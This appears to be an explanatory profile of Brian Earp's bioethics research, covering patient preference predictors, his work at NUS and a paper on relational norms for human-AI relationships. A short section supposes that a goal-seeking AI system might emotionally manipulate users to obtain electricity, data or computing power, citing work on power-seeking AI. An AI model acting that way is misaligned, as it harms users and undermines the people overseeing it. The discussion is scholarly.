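Their deeper objection would apply even if the technology worked perfectly. They argue that respecting someone's autonomy means understanding that person's reasons, and that only another autonomous person can fully do this. Keeping a human in charge wouldn't help much, because few relatives would dare to overrule a machine with a better record than their own.

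Earp's team answered the commentaries in *Let's Build It and Find Out!* (2025), in the same journal. The title adapts a line from another commentator, Meier, and reflects their view that experiments will have to settle the technical doubts. They gave a fuller answer in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), agreeing that LLMs are sensitive to wording but noting that people are too. They also regard the risk of a P4 falling back on its original training as a technical problem, because it depends partly on how engineers fine-tune the P4.

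The team answers Starke and Jox's deeper objection by saying that it helps to know what Grandpa wanted even if you don't know why he wanted it. This is convincing if the P4 only supplies evidence, but relatives may still defer to it. The team's main safeguards are that families could decline to use it and that people would remain responsible for the decision.

The 2024 paper said that a P4 need only be somewhat more accurate than surrogates to be useful. After several critics raised its costs and privacy risks, the team also conceded that the case for a P4 would be strongest if it were much more accurate.

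### Marchegiani's dilemma

A newer objection is that a P4 would be pointless even if it gave good answers. In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026), Marchegiani imagines Alice, who is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash and would be paralysed if she survived. In one version, she had messaged a close friend a month earlier that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralysed. A P4 might correctly report that she would refuse life support, but her family would learn more from the message, including when she wrote it and to whom. If Alice had never written anything relevant, the P4 would still produce an answer, but it would have to rely on patterns in other people's text, which is what critics disliked about the older predictor.

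Marchegiani thinks mixed evidence is the most realistic case. Alice might have spent years telling her family that withdrawing life support is a sin, and only recently admitted her doubts to a friend. A fine-tuned model would probably repeat the older view because it appears more often. Marchegiani would rather have AI search the patient's messages and quote the relevant ones on both sides, with their dates and sources. This would expose more private information, as Marchegiani admits, and the family would still have to interpret the messages.

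This is probably the most damaging criticism of the original design, and one of the team's own examples seems to support it. They imagine a P4 justifying its prediction by citing an old email in which a patient, John, said he would never want to be kept alive if he couldn't communicate. A search tool could find that email, but a fine-tuned model can't reliably show where its answer came from and might invent the email.

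But the dilemma is less clear-cut for a patient who left many small hints and no plain statement. A search could find some of the hints, but someone would still have to put them together. Earp and colleagues think an LLM could do this by picking up the general pattern of a person's preferences. Marchegiani expects it to fall back instead on what similar people tend to want.

### Has anyone built one?

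Two critics of the P4, Starke and Jox, came closest to building a working one. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), they and their colleagues used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to test three models that predicted whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic facts, another used information likely to be in medical records, and the third added richer information about each person's preferences. All three did better than the people's partners, with an average accuracy of up to 70.6 per cent.

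Earp's team welcomed this as a promising early result. The study shows that a computer can answer this particular question better than a spouse. But none of the three was an LLM fine-tuned on one person's writing, so we can't tell from the study whether Earp's version would work.

The team also cites a study in which LLMs used long interviews with 1,052 people to predict their answers to a survey. The models predicted the answers about 85 per cent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later. Marchegiani objects that those models were given the interview in their prompt, whereas a P4 would be fine-tuned on its material.

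In an interview with Kusterbeck for Relias Media, Earp called the P4 "still mostly theoretical" and said that a prototype was under way. The prototype was still unfinished in April 2026, and there seems to be no published test of one since. According to *Patient preference predictors revisited*, no preference predictor of any kind had entered real clinical use 18 years after the idea first appeared.

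## What has Earp done at the National University of Singapore?

Julian Savulescu moved to Singapore two years before Earp. On 28 August 2022 he became director of the Centre for Biomedical Ethics (CBmE) in the NUS medical school, initially for three years, according to NUS Medicine's *Renowned ethicist to head NUS Centre for Biomedical Ethics* (2022). He said he wanted to make the centre "the leading centre in Asia and thus in the world". The medical school's dean, Chong Yap Seng, named AI as one of the advances that ethics had to catch up with. Savulescu kept his Oxford chair on reduced hours, and Roger Crisp took over the Oxford Uehiro Centre, according to Daily Nous' *Savulescu from Oxford to NUS*.

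Earp joined CBmE in October 2024 as an associate professor, with courtesy appointments in philosophy and psychology, the two subjects of Earp's doctorate. Earp and Savulescu had worked together for more than a decade by then, but Earp's NUS profile doesn't cover how the appointment came about. In November, *Ground rules for ethical AI use needed to be successful innovation hub* (Savulescu, Earp and Porsdam Mann, 2024), written for the Singaporean public, called for rules on the ethical use of AI as a condition of successful innovation.

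Savulescu was still director in June 2025. By late November 2026, the NUS Centre for Biomedical Ethics' *People* listed him as "Head" and the legal scholar Sumytra Menon as "Director". It is unclear how they divide the job. The list also includes Porsdam Mann and other earlier collaborators of Earp's. Dominic Wilkinson, who edited the Oxford blog with Earp, is a visiting professor. John McMillan, a co-author of the 2023 paper on credit and blame, became a professor there in November 2026.

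### The lab, the joint centre and the journals

Earp directs the Experimental Bioethics, Artificial Intelligence, and Relational Moral Psychology (EARP) Lab. The name describes Earp's research fairly well.

Some of the lab's members work elsewhere, including Porsdam Mann in Copenhagen and Peng Liu at Zhejiang University in China, who studies what people think of driverless cars. In Singapore, Yuxin Liu manages the lab and wrote a doctoral thesis on how people would respond to moral advice from AI. Danni Yang studies relational norms and how people judge artificial agents. Other members' work has little to do with AI. Shengyu Zhao works on palliative care in mainland China, and one doctoral student is writing about the moral status of animals that scientists bring back from extinction.

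NUS Medicine lists a $60,000 grant to Earp from Google DeepMind for research from 2024 to 2026 on norms for human-AI relationships. Earp also helps lead two larger projects that run until 2027. One, worth about S$600,000, is about trust in AI in emergency healthcare. The other has S$3.25 million for "collective reflective equilibrium", Savulescu's method of developing policy by moving back and forth between the public's moral judgments and ethical theory.

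Earp's other directorship is at the Oxford-NUS Centre for Neuroethics and Society. Neuroethics deals with moral questions about the brain, such as who may use the data from a brain implant. The centre appears as the "Oxford–NUS Centre for Neuroethics, AI & Society" in *Neuroethics Asia 2026*, the NUS Centre for Biomedical Ethics' programme for a two-day conference in November of that year. Earp helped organise the conference. The organisers thought that a single Western outlook had shaped too much of the global debate on AI and brain technology. The programme lists Earp in the closing session, on the future of neuroethics in Asia, and in two workshops on academic publishing.

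By then Earp was running two journals. One is the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, which Earp edits with Lucy Frith of the University of Manchester and Arianne Shahvisi of Brighton and Sussex Medical School. They took over in the journal's fiftieth year, and Savulescu had edited it twice before. Earp became editor-in-chief of the other, its new open-access companion, *JME Practical Bioethics*. In NUS Medicine's announcement, Earp promised a broader and more applied journal that would emphasize rigorous empirical work, which should suit researchers in bioxphi.

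### A lonely user and a chatbot

Earp's main work on AI since the move is a long paper from February 2025 with 61 co-authors, including philosophers, psychologists, lawyers and AI researchers. Earp and Porsdam Mann were joint first authors. The other co-authors include Savulescu, Sven Nyholm, Margaret Clark, and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind.

In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues imagine a user who tells a chatbot that they feel lonely and depressed and have nobody to talk to. The chatbot replies that it has to change the topic, that it can't discuss the user's personal life, and that the user should look for help elsewhere. In a wellness app that screens mental health, this would look like a fault, and the user might complain to customer support. If the chatbot is a maths tutor, the same reply could be a sensible way to keep the lesson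 on course, and the user might even feel embarrassed about raising the subject.

So general rules about politeness or truthfulness aren't enough to judge the reply, and we also need to know the chatbot's role. This seems right, although the example also shows that knowing the role isn't always enough. A good human maths tutor who heard this from a student would probably ask whether the student was safe before going back to algebra.

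The team used Earp's relational norms model to work out what different roles require. The model divides what people expect of a relationship into care, transaction, hierarchy and mating. The team considered the objection that these norms developed between humans, whereas an AI system can't have children and, on most accounts, has no welfare to look after.

Earp and colleagues reply that what an AI system is and how people treat it are separate questions. They assume that AI systems, now and in the near future, have no conscious experiences. But users may believe that a chatbot has feelings, or play along as if it did, and may then treat it much as they would a person. The model is meant to predict how people will behave in that situation. The paper's recommendations also depend on ordinary assumptions about benefit and harm.

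### The company behind the chatbot

Anyone who uses a commercial chatbot also has a relationship with the company that provides it. Earp and colleagues compare this to hiring a nanny. The parents pay the nanny, who looks after the child without expecting anything from the child in return. The child's relationship with the nanny is mainly one of care, but it depends on that transaction.

The team points out that the comparison soon fails. Parents who could no longer afford the nanny would worry about how the child would cope, and the nanny might worry too. A company has no such concern for its users unless having it is profitable, and the chatbot can't feel concern for them at all.

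The team's main example is Replika, an AI companion app. After an update, the companions stopped responding to users' sexual advances. In the model's terms, the company had removed the mating norm and kept the care norm. Some users said the change had hurt them, and some thought it had also harmed their companion. A company can also start charging for conversations that used to be free, or encourage people to talk for longer than is good for them.

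This applies less to people who run an openly available model on their own computer, because they have much more control over what their AI system does. Earp and colleagues expect this practice to become more common.

### How AI changes the four functions

An AI system doesn't get tired or impatient and is available at any hour, so it may do some of the practical work of care better than a person. But we also want the people close to us to wish us well for our own sake, and a chatbot helps only while it is programmed to and the subscription lasts.

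This leaves companies with a dilemma. Users may be disappointed if companies keep reminding them that the chatbot doesn't really care about them, but without reminders they may trust it too much and tell it things they would otherwise keep to themselves. The paper later recommends that AI systems restate their role and limits whenever users try to go beyond them, which in effect accepts the risk of disappointing users.

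The problem is smaller where people already pay for care. Patients know a nurse is doing a job, so an AI system in a similar role is less likely to mislead them. It could also talk to thousands of people at once after a terrorist attack, or to someone too ashamed to see a human therapist.

Earp and colleagues worry that people who get used to instant attention will become less patient with their friends and partners. The evidence they cite makes this worry reasonable but doesn't prove it. Early evidence suggests that people who deal with AI agents start to expect immediate help from human agents too, but in a 2019 study, politeness to digital assistants made no difference to politeness towards other people.

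Transactions with AI are odd because nobody can do a chatbot a favour. A chatbot can still act as if the user owes it something, and if the user repays it with money or personal data, the company benefits. Users know the price of a subscription but are less likely to know what their data is worth. The team thinks companies should state the terms of this exchange more explicitly. They also expect AI to make services such as individual tutoring much cheaper.

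Hierarchy is difficult because real authority may require moral responsibility, which AI systems arguably lack. Earp and colleagues compare an AI boss to a child who gives orders to her older siblings, who may play along but have no obligation to obey. The team doesn't settle whether an AI system could ever have real authority, but they think people might come to treat one as if it had some. If an AI teacher explained things well and noticed when students were confused, the students and their parents might come to feel that the class ought to obey the AI.

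AI systems in junior roles raise the opposite problem. We expect soldiers to refuse an order to kill civilians and to take responsibility for their decision. An AI system can't take responsibility, but developers can build it to refuse some instructions, and the team says they should. They add that users can often get around these limits, and that people disagree about what the limits should be.

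As for mating, the team thinks an AI partner could help people who are isolated or very anxious, perhaps by letting them practise without fear of rejection. But a partner who always agrees and has no needs makes no demands, and people may grow by meeting demands. The team also describes a dispute about sex robots, which Earp had written about before. Some philosophers argue that sex with a robot can only be simulated rape, because a robot can't consent. Others reply that a thing without feelings doesn't need to consent. A robot might also be built to model consent and refusal, which could encourage better behaviour towards people.

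Many roles combine several functions. A caregiver, for example, sometimes has to overrule the person they look after. Should an AI caregiver lock the door to stop an elderly patient from wandering off? One option in the paper is to let people decide in advance, while still competent, when the AI may overrule them, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast.

### AI that could threaten people in general

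Earp and colleagues deal only briefly with the danger that AI could pose to humanity, in a discussion of care where they ask whether AI systems have needs. A system with goals may need electricity, data or computing power to achieve them, even if it feels nothing. The team sees "a very serious risk" that these needs will conflict with those of the system's user, or of people in general, and cites a 2022 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on whether AI that seeks power could threaten human existence.

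Their main concern here is that an AI system that can act like a friend could manipulate a user's emotions to get what it needs. They don't estimate how likely this is or explain how to stop AI systems from acquiring dangerous goals. They propose suitable norms, including norms about how AI systems express emotion. These might protect a lonely user, but they wouldn't help against a system that could get what it needed without befriending anyone.

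### Advice to designers, users and regulators

Earp and colleagues want developers to decide what role an AI system should play and to be open about it. They suggest surveying users from time to time to find out whether people have begun to see an AI tutor as a friend. They also say companies should not make users dependent on a chatbot to keep them talking or paying.

They advise users to remember that the company may not share their interests, particularly when they use an AI therapist or romantic partner. Users can get a rough sense of a system's reliability by trying it on something unimportant that they already know well. The team recognises that not everyone has the time or education for this, and wants good teaching material available from the first years of school. Earp, Savulescu and others have argued elsewhere that AI ethics should be mandatory for schoolchildren.

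Earp and colleagues' main example for regulators is the European Union's AI Act, which classes certain AI systems in education as high-risk. They think this classification is too broad. An AI tutor could affect young children's emotional development, and they suggest that some relationships between children and AI may need an age limit, like Australia's for social media. With adult learners, they are more concerned about transparency and fair access.

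They also suggest that regulators could make companies state publicly what role each system has and how it should behave in that role. Companies would also have to disclose how they make money from the system, because a chatbot that depends on advertising might recommend products to someone who thinks of it as a friend.

This would work best for products with one clear purpose. It is harder to see what a company should declare for a general chatbot like ChatGPT, which might help someone with homework and then listen to their problems. The team suggests giving each system a main role and limiting its other roles. They also concede that companies might disclose only part of the truth, which is another reason for the user surveys.

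Earp and two co-authors wrote a shorter version for The Conversation, which Stuff republished. They concentrated on payment. People don't normally pay their friends, and treating a friend as a customer tends to hurt their feelings. They thought researchers should ask how someone will feel about an AI friend when she knows she is paying for it, but they didn't offer an answer.

### What do people expect of AI?

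Earp has also helped to test these ideas. *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms*, which Earp co-wrote in 2025, proposes bioxphi experiments that vary only whether one partner in a relationship is a person or an AI system. For example, researchers might ask how important it is for a teacher to support and encourage a student. Similar questions about the other functions would give a full picture of what people expect from human and AI teachers.

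*Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction*, by Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues including Savulescu and Earp, reports a survey of 432 adults in the United States. Participants imagined the world ten years from now and considered seven relationships, including those between teacher and student, close friends, and romantic partners. Depending on the version, each relationship was between two people or between a person and a superintelligent AI. Participants rated how far each partner should act in line with each of the four functions.

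They often rejected care and mating in relationships with AI, even where they strongly endorsed them between people. They also wanted humans to have at least as much authority as the AI in nearly every relationship. For example, they thought a human student should have as much authority as an AI teacher.

Some expectations hardly changed. The researchers compared the ratings with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is 0 if two sets of ratings have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap. The statistic was only 0.08 for romantic behaviour between teacher and student, because people thought such behaviour inappropriate in both cases. It was 0.15 for transaction between romantic partners. Neither difference was statistically significant.

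These results are evidence against the idea that people will expect the same of an AI teacher or friend as of a human one, but they are weaker evidence about how people will behave. Someone who says that an AI shouldn't act as a caring friend may feel differently after talking to one every day for six months. The survey also asked about an imaginary superintelligence, which people may have found frightening. All the participants were in the United States. Earp and colleagues note in the longer paper that some people in Japan hold funerals for robot companions, so a survey there might get quite different results.

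### *Me, Myself, & AI*

Earp has a contract with MIT Press for a book, *Me, Myself, & AI*. The title suggests it will be more about AI models of particular people, like AUTOGEN and the P4, than about AI friends and tutors. In Singapore, Earp has continued to write about such models, including papers on whether a "digital duplicate" affects the value of the person it copies and whether one could count as extending someone's life.

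Earp's other two books under contract are on older interests of his. They are *Private: The Right to Genital Autonomy*, for the University of Chicago Press, and a book on the ethics of gender, for Polity Press.
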